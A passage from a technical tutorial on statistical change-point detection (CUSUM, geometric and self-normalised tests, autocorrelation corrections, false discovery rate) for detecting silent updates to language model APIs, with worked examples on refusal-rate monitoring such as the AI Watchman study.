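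The simplest version alarms when a single gap between refusals is too short. Its strictest setting alarms only on two refusals in a row, but even that has an ARL of about 2,550 calls at a 2% refusal rate, so it can't run for long without a false alarm. If the rate doubles to 4%, it takes an average of 650 calls to alarm. A Bernoulli CUSUM with the same ARL takes about 260 because it also uses earlier gaps.

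Requiring two short gaps in a row lengthens the ARL, but the chart still detects changes more slowly than a CUSUM. Mousavi and Reynolds compared a two-gap chart with a CUSUM adapted to correlated data, at a baseline rate of 0.1% and an ARL of about 124,000 observations. The two-gap chart took 30,978 observations to detect a doubling of the rate, and the CUSUM took 12,308.

A geometric CUSUM accumulates the gaps. If $Y_j$ is the number of calls up to and including the next refusal, the total is

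$$G_j=\max(0,\ G_{j-1}+m-Y_j)$$

In the 2% to 4% example, $m$ is about 35. A gap of 10 adds 25 to the total, and a gap of 60 subtracts 25. The user has to update the chart only after a refusal.

Several studies reported that the geometric CUSUM outperforms the Bernoulli CUSUM, but the two are the same procedure with different starting points. A geometric CUSUM that starts at zero corresponds to a Bernoulli CUSUM with a head start of $(m-1)/m$, or almost one refusal. In one published comparison, this hidden head start made the geometric chart look much faster, with a delay of 1,018 observations against 1,514. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, showed by exact calculation that the two charts perform identically once their starting points match. The head start helps only shortly after the chart starts, so a monitor that runs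 for months soon loses the benefit.

To detect a fall in refusals, the chart adds up long gaps between refusals instead of short ones. It must check the current gap after every answer, because a chart that waited for the next refusal would never alarm if refusals stopped completely. Bourke (2019), in *Detecting a Downward Shift in a Proportion Using a Geometric CUSUM Chart*, uses this continuous check and tabulates settings for baseline rates from 0.1% to 20%. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* tabulates settings for increases from baselines of 0.1% to 4%. Falls are harder to detect. By the approximation above, detecting a drop from 2% to 1% takes about 1,600 calls with an ARL of 100,000, more than twice as many as detecting a doubling.

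### AI Watchman

The largest public attempt to follow refusals over time is AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues ran in summer 2025 and describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and used the same version of each page throughout. About every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of the pages, testing DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They also checked the pages weekly with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier for harmful content. Software counted a response as a refusal if it contained an error code or a phrase from a list.

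Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. This matched OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. Dai and colleagues also reported two changes that OpenAI had not announced:

- Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%.
- In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate for the same category reached 30% about a week later.

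They didn't test either change for significance, and they sent each prompt only once per round. The rise for abortion on GPT-5 came from two pages, apparently out of ten. If each change were equally likely to go either way, two would go the same way half the time. The Israel topic probably also had about ten pages, so at least four outcomes changed, and four would all go the same way one time in eight. Both cases also stood out among 52 categories and several models, which makes a chance finding even more likely.

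Repeated queries provide better evidence for abortion. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" in 88 of 100 new attempts and avoided repeating it in the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals had probably increased, but they had no set of 100 attempts from before the rise. GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 attempts, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. A single answer per round can therefore badly misrepresent how often the model refuses a page.

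The overall counts are more informative. A full round had 3,774 entries, apparently because some pages belong to several topics. The table compares the number of refusals in each full round with the predicted binomial standard deviation.

| Endpoint | Refusals per full round | Binomial standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint, from June 2025 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 89, 89, 90, 90 | 9.4 |
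| DeepSeek, English | 98, 95, 94, 95, 96 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 104, 104, 103 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 183, 194 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | 29, 44 | 6.0 |

DeepSeek's counts vary far less than the formula predicts, which can happen with fixed prompts, so ten extra refusals from DeepSeek would be a clear sign of change. GPT-5's rise from 29 to 44 gives a p-value of about 0.08 in a test that treats the two rounds as independent samples. Comparing the rounds page by page would be more sensitive.

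### Changes in the monitor itself

Some rounds of AI Watchman were incomplete, which can look like a change in the model. DeepSeek's English refusal rate rose from 2.5% on 14 August to 4.7% on 29 August, but the later round contained only 1,480 entries. Across all rounds, this endpoint switched between refusing and answering on only seven pages, so the rise must come almost entirely from which pages the round included. The reported Israel rise for GPT-4.1 is measured from the 18 August round, which was also incomplete.

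From 15 August 2025, when a GPT model's refusal cited length, the system cut the page to 19,000 characters and tried again. In GPT-4.1's first round, 103 of 166 refusals had cited length. If every retry had succeeded, the count would have dropped to 63 without any change to the model. All the GPT rounds in the published table of counts date from 15 August or later, so this rule can't explain the reported rises. But a chart that joined the earlier and later rounds could show a change point caused by the change in the monitor.

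The list of refusal phrases can also cause errors. Dai and colleagues needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5, and a model that only rewords its refusals could seem to refuse less. A user can avoid many such errors by storing the full answers and applying any new rule to the old ones too. That wouldn't fix the retry rule, because the system never sent shortened versions of the earlier pages.

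### Partial rollouts

A provider may send only some requests to a changed model, as a test or by mistake. If a share $s$ of requests reaches it, a shift of $\delta$ in the average score shrinks to $s\delta$, and the number of samples needed for a test with given error rates grows as $1/(s\delta)^2$. In its worst hour, Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests. Detecting a change at that share takes $1/0.16^2\approx39$ times as many samples as detecting the same change in all requests.

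For example, if the changed model refuses 4% of requests and the old one 2%, the endpoint as a whole refuses 2.32%. With an ARL of 100,000 calls and a chart tuned to this smaller rise, the detection delay grows from 690 calls to about 9,500, or 48 days at 200 calls a day. The increase is 14-fold rather than 39-fold because the retuned chart reaches the same ARL with a lower threshold.

Dilution hampers detection much less when the changed model gives an answer that the old one never gave. Each call then has a 16% chance of revealing the change, so the user needs only about six times as many calls as for a full rollout. Eighteen calls have a 96% chance of producing at least one such answer. However, the user needs a long baseline to be confident that the old model never gives an answer, because one that is missing from 50 baseline responses could still have a true probability of up to 6%.

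These calculations assume that the provider chooses at random which requests go to the new version. If it assigns whole accounts to one version instead, a monitor with a single account observes either the full change or none of it, however many calls it makes.

### Getting more evidence from each query

Most answers to ordinary prompts provide almost no information about refusals, so the most effective remedy is to choose prompts near the refusal boundary. If an update doubles the odds of refusal, a 2% refusal rate rises to 3.9%, and a 50% rate rises to 67%. The prompt with the 50% rate provides nearly eight times as much information per call. At 40 calls a fortnight and an ARL of two years, using such prompts cuts the detection delay from about 250 calls to 68, which is less than two rounds.

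The user can find prompts near the refusal boundary by trial and error, as with near-tied prompts. But a prompt that drew five refusals in ten trials may have a true refusal rate of 30% or 70%, so the baseline should come from new answers rather than the trials used to select it. The resulting series measures where the boundary lies on a few sensitive topics, not how often ordinary users meet a refusal. After an update, the prompts may no longer be near the boundary.

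Pooling several topics into one series helps when they change together. If ten equally large topics all shift, the pooled series detects the change roughly ten times as fast as one topic alone, but if only one of them shifts, pooling makes detection about ten times slower.

Graded scores keep information that a yes-or-no count discards. Suppose a model answers 94% of prompts fully, answers 4% partially and refuses 2%, and an update doubles the rates of partial answers and refusals. After the update, a CUSUM that adds the log-likelihood ratio of each category gains 0.025 nats per call on average, about three times as much as one that counts only refusals. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), Höhle found that such categorical charts outperform continuous approximations in public health surveillance.

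GPT-5 often gave a partial answer, such as a summary or a redacted version, instead of refusing outright, and AI Watchman left these responses out of its refusal rate. Grading partial answers takes more work. Dai and colleagues built classifiers to do it but had to review hundreds of responses by hand, and decided against adding the classifiers to the regular monitoring. If another language model does the grading, a silent update to that model can produce a false change point, so a self-hosted open-weight grader is safer.

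### Cheap labels with a few good ones

Automatic grading is cheap but biased, and human grading is accurate but expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In each round, a grader labels $N$ answers automatically, and people label another $n$, which the grader labels too. Let $u$ be a human label and $\tilde u$ an automatic one. The estimated rate is

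$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde u_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i-\eta\,\tilde u_i\right)$$

The second term corrects the grader's bias, so $\hat R$ is correct on average however inaccurate the grader is. With $\eta=1$, if the grader finds 3% refusals overall but overstates the rate by one percentage point on the human-checked answers, the estimate is 2%. The weight $\eta$ determines how much the estimate relies on the grader, and the method sets it from past rounds.

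The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since the start exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, which Zhang and colleagues usually set at 25%. In their language-model experiment, each step had one true label and 15 automatic ones, and the questions became harder from step 200. The true average crossed the limit at step 280. The method that combined both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. With the adaptive weight, the alarm came earlier when the grader was better, at step 509 on average with the weakest grader and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

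The gain can vanish for rare behaviours. Suppose a grader is wrong on 2% of answers, equally often in each direction, and the refusal rate is also 2%. With $\eta=1$, the correction from 100 human labels has a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as an estimate from those labels alone. The best weight reduces the variance by only about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues also show that the combined estimate has a wider possible range, which loosens its bounds. It therefore speeds up detection only if the grader reduces the variance enough to compensate. Because the monitor averages over everything since the start, a change after a long stable period moves the average slowly.

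### Querying more when the evidence rises

Cost often limits the number of calls. One AI Watchman round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and Dai and colleagues estimate that repeating queries to measure the variation could multiply the cost by a hundred. A flexible schedule makes fewer calls in quiet periods and more when something looks wrong.

A variable-interval chart shortens the wait until the next round when the CUSUM total is high. At 40 calls a fortnight, a chart designed to detect a doubled refusal rate needs about 240 calls after the change to raise an alarm, which takes six rounds. If the first two rounds after the change raise the total noticeably, the user can send the remaining 160 calls the same day and get the alarm after about three weeks instead of 12.

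The data-efficient CUSUM saves calls when the answers favour the unchanged model. It lets the total fall below zero, then skips calls while the total climbs back at a fixed rate. The pause is longer when the latest answers favour the unchanged model more strongly, because they push the total lower.

*The SPRT chart for monitoring a proportion* (1998) varies the number of calls in each round instead. Each round runs a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios call by call and stops as soon as the total is strong enough evidence for one of the two rates. To distinguish a rate of 2% from 4%, with one false alarm in 52 rounds and a 90% chance of detecting the rise in any one round, the test needs about 340 calls per round on average while the model is unchanged. A test with a fixed number of calls would need about 730.

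All these schedules can miss a fault that begins and ends during a pause. Extra calls after an unlucky round also make the next false alarm come sooner in calendar time, so the threshold has to account for the number of calls the schedule will make. A burst of 160 calls in one afternoon may provide less evidence than 160 calls spread over two months, because the calls in the burst all reach the same servers under similar load.

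## When successive measurements are correlated

The CUSUM chart in the running example has an ARL of 938 days only if each day's score is independent of the others. On a live endpoint, a bad score one day may make a bad score the next day more likely. Answers collected on the same day can also share an error.

### Where the correlation comes from

Numerical noise varies with the load on a provider's servers, which changes with the hour and the weekday, so all 200 calls in a single burst are affected alike. A provider may also keep a customer's requests on one pool of machines for days and then move them to a pool with different chips. If the two most likely tokens for a prompt are almost tied, the model can give the same wrong answer for as long as the requests stay on one pool, so reusing prompts makes errors come in runs.

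The monitor itself can add correlation. Two successive seven-day moving averages share six of their seven days, so their correlation is 6/7 even if the daily scores are independent. Prompts that paraphrase each other tend to fail together. Distances measured from one stored baseline sample all contain that sample's error. This shared error is harmless only if the chart's baseline mean is calculated from distances to the same sample.

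*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much answers vary without any update. With identical prompts at temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini, reached through an API, and 9% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, run locally with one request at a time. Because both the model and the way it was served differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the servers. It also shows only the size of the variation, and a user needs the time of each answer to find out how long a deviation lasts.

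### Shared errors within a day

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same day, each scored as right or wrong. It multiplies the variance of an average of $n$ answers by the design effect:

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

For $n=200$ and $\rho=0.02$ the design effect is 4.98, so the 200 calls carry as much information as about 40 independent ones. The standard deviation of the daily share of correct answers rises from 2.8 to 6.3 percentage points. If the user still standardises with 2.8, the chart raises a false alarm about every 21 days. If the user instead estimates the standard deviation from real baseline days, these false alarms go away, but the routing fault from the first section is now a shift of only half a standard deviation, and the chart takes about 37 days to detect it instead of 8.5.

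Adding calls to the same burst hardly helps, because with $\rho=0.02$ a burst of any size carries less information than 50 independent calls. Spreading the 200 calls over eight rounds of 25 at different hours raises the effective number to 135, if the errors shared within each round are independent between rounds.

Even an intraclass correlation of 0.02 is quite severe, because it means that the model's underlying accuracy varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If the standard deviation is only one point, $\rho$ is about 0.0006 and the 200 calls are still equivalent to 178 independent calls. With fresh prompts, the user can estimate the design effect by dividing the observed variance of the daily shares by the binomial variance. With fixed prompts, the binomial formula overstates the independent noise, so the divisor should be the variance calculated prompt by prompt.

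### Errors that last for days

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own past. The simplest model for it is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each score keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous deviation and adds a new, independent error $a_t$:

$$z_t=\varphi z_{t-1}+a_t$$

The correlation between scores $j$ days apart is then $\varphi^j$. A long sum of such scores varies more than a sum of independent ones, because deviations in the same direction pile up. The long-run variance measures this. It is the ordinary variance $\gamma_0$ plus twice the sum of the autocovariances $\gamma_j$ at all lags:

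$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j=\gamma_0\,\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}\quad\text{for an AR(1) series}$$

For $\varphi=0.3$ the long-run variance is 1.86 times the ordinary variance. In 1974 Johnson and Bagshaw approximated the CUSUM total of a correlated series by a diffusion, a random walk in continuous time, as Chin (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, recounts. Putting the long-run variance into Siegmund's formula follows the same idea. With $\gamma_0=1$ and $b=h+1.166$ as before,

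$$\mathrm{ARL}\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}}{2k^2}\left(e^{2kb/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}}-\frac{2kb}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}}-1\right)=3.71\times(27.7-3.3-1)\approx 87\text{ days}$$

The chance of a false alarm within a year rises from 32% to about 98%.

The 87-day figure is approximate. If the overshoot correction of 1.166 grows with the long-run standard deviation, the ARL is about 112 days. Exact values are harder to calculate than for independent scores, because tomorrow's total depends on today's score as well as today's total. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) therefore solves two-dimensional integral equations by random simulation. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) evaluates ARLs numerically for AR(1) data with added measurement error, and a dissertation of the same title gives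 design tables. For a single endpoint, simulating the chart on an AR(1) series is simpler and shows how individual waits vary.

Autocorrelation does little harm to a Shewhart chart, because the chart doesn't add scores up. Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003), in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, calculated that the limits giving an ARL of 370 observations are 3.00 standard deviations for independent data, 2.98 at $\varphi=0.5$ and 2.71 at $\varphi=0.9$. At a fixed limit, autocorrelation lengthens this chart's ARL. A CUSUM chart does add scores up, so a run of correlated errors looks like a small lasting shift.

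At $\varphi=0.3$, raising the threshold from $h=5$ to about 9 restores the ARL to 938 days, but the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10.3 days to about 17.

### Estimating the long-run variance

The user has to estimate $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}$ from the baseline. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) automated this step for a chart that doesn't assume a normal distribution. A common estimator sums the sample autocovariances up to a maximum lag, called the bandwidth, with weights that decline towards zero. A bandwidth that is too small misses part of the correlation, while one that is too large makes the estimate noisier.

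An undetected shift in the mean does more damage. It puts early scores on one side of the overall average and late scores on the other, which produces a strong positive correlation in the estimate. For example, a series might have 100 independent daily scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift after day 50. A test compares the averages of the two halves, using a bandwidth of ten days and linearly declining weights.

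| Size of the shift | Difference in true standard errors | Difference in estimated standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.1 |

Tripling the shift barely strengthens the evidence, and if the data also determine the bandwidth, a larger shift can increase the bandwidth and reduce power. *Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series* (2021) and *A general approach to the joint asymptotic analysis of statistics from sub-samples* (2013) both describe this problem, called non-monotonic power, which Vogelsang reported in 1999. Estimating the autocovariances around separate means before and after each candidate date avoids most of the inflation in the estimated variance when there is only one change, but leaves little data for each estimate.

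### Charting the prediction errors

Another remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and chart the errors, called residuals. For an AR(1) series, the residual is $e_t=z_t-\varphi z_{t-1}$. If the prediction model is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary threshold applies.

Taking residuals removes part of the shift. When the mean of $z_t$ moves by $\delta$, the first residual also moves by $\delta$, but later predictions are based on scores that include the shift, so later residuals move by only $(1-\varphi)\delta$. With $\varphi=0.3$, a shift of 1 moves the residual by 1 on the first day and by 0.7 after that. A CUSUM chart on the residuals takes about 17 days to detect this shift, no faster than a chart on the scores with the higher threshold.

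Strong correlation slows detection much more. In Chin's simulations with an ARL of 500, an optimised EWMA chart detected a shift of 1.5 residual standard deviations after 5.5 observations when the data were independent, but needed 130 when $\varphi=0.9$. At $\varphi=0.9$, the standard deviation of the series is more than twice that of its residuals, so the shift is also smaller relative to the data.

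Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, search the residuals for the pattern that a shift leaves. For each candidate date $d$ in a moving window that ends at the current time $T$, they estimate the size of the shift. For an AR(1) series, with $\eta=1-\varphi$, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta_d=\frac{e_d+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{T-d}e_{d+i}}{1+(T-d)\,\eta^2}$$

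The first residual gets full weight and later ones get weight $\eta$. The chart raises an alarm when the largest estimate, divided by its standard error, exceeds a threshold set by simulation. On simulated AR(1) data, the chart detected changes about as quickly as a well-tuned CUSUM chart on the residuals and was more likely to identify the correct date.

All residual charts depend on the fitted model. Suppose $\varphi$ is really 0.5 and the user estimates 0.3. The residuals are still correlated, their long-run variance is again 1.86 times their ordinary variance, and the ARL is back to about 87 days. An estimate from a 30-day baseline has a standard error of about 0.16, so an error of this size is not unusual.

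### Shuffling and resampling in blocks

An ordinary permutation test, such as the one used with logprob tracking, is invalid for correlated measurements because not every order of them is equally likely. Shuffling breaks up runs of good and bad days, so the shuffled differences are too small and the observed difference looks unusually large. With $\varphi=0.3$, a test at the 5% level that compares one long period with another falsely detects a change about 15% of the time. A test that shuffles the 400 individual answers from two days, with an intraclass correlation of 0.02, falsely detects one about 38% of the time.

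A block permutation test shuffles whole days or weeks and keeps the order within each block. It needs many blocks. With four weeks of data before a suspected update and four weeks after, there are 70 ways to split the eight weeks into two groups of four, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three weeks on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the test cannot reach the 5% level. The blocks must also be interchangeable, which rules out a series with a trend.

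The block bootstrap can set the threshold of a CUSUM chart without a model of the correlation. The user joins randomly drawn blocks of consecutive baseline measurements into many long artificial series, runs the chart on them, and adjusts $h$ until the average wait for an alarm reaches the target. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) designs its chart this way because the data's distribution and autocorrelation are unknown. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) restricts the simple bootstrap, which draws single observations, to uncorrelated data.

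Blocks must be long enough to span most of the correlation. For $\varphi=0.3$, seven-day blocks reproduce a long-run variance of 1.68 instead of the true 1.86, because correlation is lost wherever two blocks join. They also preserve the weekly cycle if each starts on the same weekday. But a 60-day baseline contains only eight separate weeks, and the artificial series can't include any kind of bad week missing from the baseline. A threshold for an ARL of 938 days depends heavily on such rare weeks. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) instead removes the correlation first with an autoregressive model, which again risks using the wrong model.

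### Self-normalisation

Shao and Zhang proposed a test in 2010 that needs neither a bandwidth nor an estimate of the long-run variance. It divides the usual measure of a change by the wandering of the series itself. Let $S_{a,b}$ be the sum of the scores from day $a$ to day $b$ in a record of $n$ days. For a candidate change after day $k$,

$$T(k)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(S_{1,k}-\frac{k}{n}S_{1,n}\right)$$

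$$V(k)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left(S_{1,t}-\frac{t}{k}S_{1,k}\right)^2+\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}\left(S_{t,n}-\frac{n-t+1}{n-k}S_{k+1,n}\right)^2\right]$$

The test statistic is the largest value of $T(k)^2/V(k)$. Stronger correlation raises the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion, so in long series the critical value doesn't depend on how strong the correlation is. The denominator uses deviations from separate means before and after day $k$, so a single change at day $k$ doesn't inflate it, and power keeps rising with the size of the shift.

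The test is weak near the ends of the record. With 500 observations, *Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series* found it almost powerless against changes 5% or 95% of the way through the series, so it would be a poor way to check for a recent update. A second change is also a problem, because it falls inside one of the two parts and inflates $V(k)$. *A General Framework For Constructing Locally Self-Normalized Multiple-Change-Point Tests* (2022) addresses this by comparing neighbouring stretches of data instead of using the whole record.

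The cancellation also fails if the noise changes over time, for instance because an endpoint's load becomes more erratic. Heinrichs and Mies (2026), in *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity*, constructed a statistic whose critical value stays the same even when the noise changes. In their simulations, it was more conservative than competing bootstrap tests, considerably more powerful against multiple changes, and closer to its nominal error rate in larger samples with highly unstable noise.

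These tests analyse finished records. *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (2018) extends self-normalisation to monitoring, but only for statistics that compare the data before and after each candidate date. Normalising without that separation would greatly reduce the test's power, so a user can't simply divide the one-line CUSUM total by a measure of its own variation.

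### Batches and matching hours

Averaging scores over longer periods weakens the correlation between them. If daily scores have $\varphi=0.3$, the correlation between successive weekly averages is about 0.05, and an ordinary CUSUM chart on the weekly averages is nearly correct. It detects a shift of one standard deviation in two to three weeks, not much later than the adjusted daily charts. The added delay is greater for a large fault, which a daily chart could catch the next morning. Averaging also fails if the correlation lasts longer than the averaging period, as it would if a provider moved an account between pools once a month.

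The user can remove predictable cycles more directly by comparing each score with earlier scores from the same hour and weekday. But a week has 168 hourly slots, and after four weeks each slot has only four scores, so its average has a standard error of half the standard deviation of a single score. Estimating one effect for each hour and one for each weekday takes only 30 parameters, but assumes the daily pattern is the same on Sundays as on Mondays. Neither method removes irregular disturbances such as a product launch or a public holiday.

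Sending every round at the same hour avoids the daily cycle. The monitor then can't detect a fault that appears only at other hours, and Anthropic's routing error varied in severity from hour to hour.

### Series that drift without an update

Some series drift even when the provider has changed nothing. If a probe asks who currently holds an office, the stored answer eventually goes out of date, and a growing number of customers can raise the load month by month. A chart with a frozen baseline will eventually raise an alarm on such a drift, whatever its threshold. Charting the day-to-day differences removes a steady drift but reduces a lasting shift to a single spike, so the CUSUM chart has no sustained deviation to accumulate.

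A control series is often better. The user sends the same prompts to an open-weight model on their own machine and subtracts its score from the API model's. This can cancel the effect of grading changes if they affect both models equally, but it can't cancel the effect of changes in the provider's load. Subtracting also adds noise. If the two series are independent and equally noisy, a shift of one standard deviation in the API model's score is only 0.71 standard deviations in the difference.

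In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) reports an extreme case of drift. He gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B dialogues of 100 turns in which they had to keep track of, say, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. He kept the difficulty constant in some dialogues so that he could use them to set the detectors' thresholds. But the models' own earlier replies stayed in the conversation, and accuracy collapsed even in these dialogues. In the easy ones, it was only 10–14% after turn 20, compared with 82–86% when a correct summary of the current state replaced the history.

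When the detectors monitored accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms at 5%, because the dialogues used to define normal behaviour were already deteriorating from the first turn. The running example avoids this particular drift because every probe starts a new conversation, but a monitor of a chat product with memory, or of an agent that works through long tasks, would encounter it.

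In a separate replay, Şenol joined completed sessions into a sequence that switched from fresh contexts to accumulated history partway through. He set the thresholds using 2,000 random orderings of unchanged sessions. Shuffling is reasonable here because the sessions were separate, unlike the turns of one dialogue. The best configuration detected only 6.7% of the switches.

Detection is difficult partly because the streams are short. At a 5% false-alarm rate for a single look, a window of 20 turns from one dialogue has an 80% chance of revealing a drop from 80% accuracy only if the drop is at least 24 points, even when the answers are independent. A lag-one autocorrelation of 0.3 would raise this minimum to about 33 points. Pooling six dialogues lowers it to 10 points if the answers are independent. With the correct summaries, a CUSUM chart on such pools detected all three kinds of scheduled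 change in both models used for validation.

However, each of those models had only two unchanged pools for checking false alarms. Even if neither had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 5%, with the same confidence, takes 59 independent unchanged streams with no alarms.

### Defining a change given the past

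In Şenol's dialogues, accuracy fell while the model stayed the same. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes a definition of change that can distinguish such a fall from a change in the model. The monitor reduces each interaction (a prompt, a response and any feedback from users or tools) to a score $Z_t$, which may depend on earlier interactions. Xie argues that for language models, the more relevant event may be a change in the conditional distribution of $Z_t$ given everything observed before it, rather than in its overall distribution.

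By this definition, a model has been updated if the same history now leads to different scores. A model that makes more mistakes as its conversation grows has not changed, as long as it would always have made them after the same history. The AR(1) residual chart applies this idea in a simple form, treating yesterday's score as the only relevant history.

The e-detectors described earlier also depend on conditional expectations, because the expected share of wrong answers must not exceed its limit whatever happened the day before. With $\varphi=0.3$, a day that is two standard deviations worse than average raises the next day's expected share of wrong answers from 20% to about 21.7%, which exceeds a limit of 20%.

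To apply the definition, a user would have to record the full history of each interaction and learn from the baseline how scores depend on it. The baseline must contain the kinds of history that occur later, or the monitor will report a change in the model when only the conversations are unfamiliar. Xie presents the framework without an experiment or a method for estimating the conditional distribution. He bases it on the observable history because a model's internal state is often inaccessible in deployment. For an API, the observable history leaves out the provider's load and choice of machine, which may cause much of the correlation. Response times partly reflect the load, and a user can include them in the prediction. Apart from them, only the earlier scores reflect these conditions.

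## Watching many prompts and measures at once

Monitoring several series at once requires higher thresholds. Suppose a user tracks 25 endpoints with three scores each and runs a one-sided CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ on every series. Each chart has an ARL of 938 days, but the 75 charts together raise a false alarm about every 938/75 = 12.5 days. The chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 91%.

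### What extra charts cost

To raise only one false alarm a year between them, the 75 charts each need an ARL of 75 × 365 = 27,375 days. In Siegmund's formula, with $b=h+1.166$ as before, this means

$$\frac{e^{b}-b-1}{0.5}=27{,}375,\qquad\text{so } b\approx9.53\ \text{ and }\ h\approx8.4$$

The delay for a shift of one standard deviation is then $(e^{-b}+b-1)/0.5\approx17$ days, compared with 10.3 at $h=5$.

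False alarms are now 29 times rarer, and the delay is less than seven days longer. The ARL grows like $2e^b$ and the delay like $2(b-1)$, so multiplying the ARL by $N$ adds about $2\log N$ days. For other shifts, the factor 2 becomes $1/D(f_1\|f_0)$, as in Lorden's formula. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and found that the delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the ARL, at the predicted eight observations per unit. For a shift that small, a 75-fold increase in the ARL adds about 35 days to the delay.

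The calculation treats the charts as independent. Charts of three scores computed from the same answers tend to alarm together, so the average wait for the first false alarm is longer than 12.5 days, but several charts may then alarm at once.

### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

Multiplying each chart's ARL by the number of charts is a form of Bonferroni correction. It can be stricter than needed when many series have changed, because a user with ten true alarms may not mind one false one. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported changes that are false, allows for this.

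The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR for ordinary tests. With $K$ tests at level $\alpha$, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/K$, then reports the tests with the $k$ smallest p-values. For 75 series at the 5% level, Bonferroni reports a series only if its p-value is below 0.00067. If ten series have p-values below about 0.0067, Benjamini-Hochberg reports all ten.

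Applying this every day to a set of charts doesn't control the FDR at the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of one. If nothing ever changes, a user who waits for the first alarm will eventually get one, and everything reported then is false. A longer ARL only delays this. Controlling the FDR on each fixed date doesn't prevent it, because the user picks the reporting date by looking at the data.

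Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time, and call the result error over patience:

$$\sup_{\text{change dates}}\ \sup_{\tau}\ \frac{\mathrm{FDR}(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}\le\alpha$$

Here $\tau$ is any rule for when to stop and report. If the user expects to monitor for at most $B$ days, the FDR is at most $\alpha B$.

Their procedure runs one e-detector per series and reports the $k$ series with the largest totals, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th largest total is at least $K/(k\alpha)$. With $K=75$ series and $\alpha=1/365$, a single changed series must reach 27,375, but ten series that change together need to reach only about 2,740 each. For shifts of one standard deviation, the lower threshold shortens the detection delay by up to $2\log10\approx4.6$ days. Setting $\alpha=1/365$ guarantees an ARL of at least a year. An FDR of 5% over an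 expected year of monitoring needs thresholds 20 times as high, which adds about six days to the delay.

The series may depend on each other, provided that each e-detector remains valid for a user who sees all of them. In simulations, the procedure detected changes sooner than a CUSUM method with time-adjusted thresholds and found more of the true changes. Methods that pool all the evidence into one alarm can be faster still, because they don't have to identify which series changed.

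Controlling the FDR therefore suits someone who watches 25 unrelated endpoints and needs a list of those to investigate. When 200 prompts go to one endpoint, an update is a single event that changes the responses to some of them, so pooling the evidence across prompts makes more sense.

### One update seen through 200 prompts

The running example averages 200 answers into one score. Suppose instead that each prompt has its own graded daily score, standardised against its own baseline so that higher values are worse, and that the noise is independent between prompts. The user could then test three quantities each day:

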